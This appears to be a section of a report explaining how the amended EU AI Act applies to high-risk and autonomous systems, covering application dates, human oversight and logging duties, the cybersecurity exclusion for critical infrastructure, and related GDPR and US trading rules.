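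| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III were due in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because of problems with technical standards.

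The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

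The Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A fast controller could probably act alone if people can supervise and stop it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

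High-risk systems must also record relevant events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would be a sensible minimum for the office too, since the Mandiant figures showed that intruders can stay hidden for months.

Most of the security tasks above fall outside these duties. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. The draft guidance in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* therefore excludes a system that watches an energy grid's network for intruders and alerts staff, but includes one that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down the grid.

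An agent that could disconnect grid equipment in response to an intruder would be a harder case because, unlike the system the Commission excludes, it wouldn't work independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid.

In a hospital or factory, the duties may cover the equipment under test even when they don't cover the testing agent. An AI system in a medical device could be classed as high-risk from August 2028. For industrial machines, the 2026 regulation moves most of the requirements into the EU's machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent rules that apply by the same date.

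The Commission's draft guidance counts AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic flow. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), for the AI to count as high-risk, its operator must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that a government has designated as essential under another EU law. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another.

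Whether the Act applies also depends on the type of controller. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a fixed attack script. It may cover a classical planner, because the 2026 regulation lists systems based on search and optimisation among the types of AI that official assessors may have to examine.

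Some older laws also apply. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It often gives that person a right to human intervention, for example after software refuses them a loan. In the United States, the market access rule requires stockbrokers to have automatic controls that block orders above set financial limits. The rule also covers programs without AI, and the SEC charged Knight Capital with breaking it.
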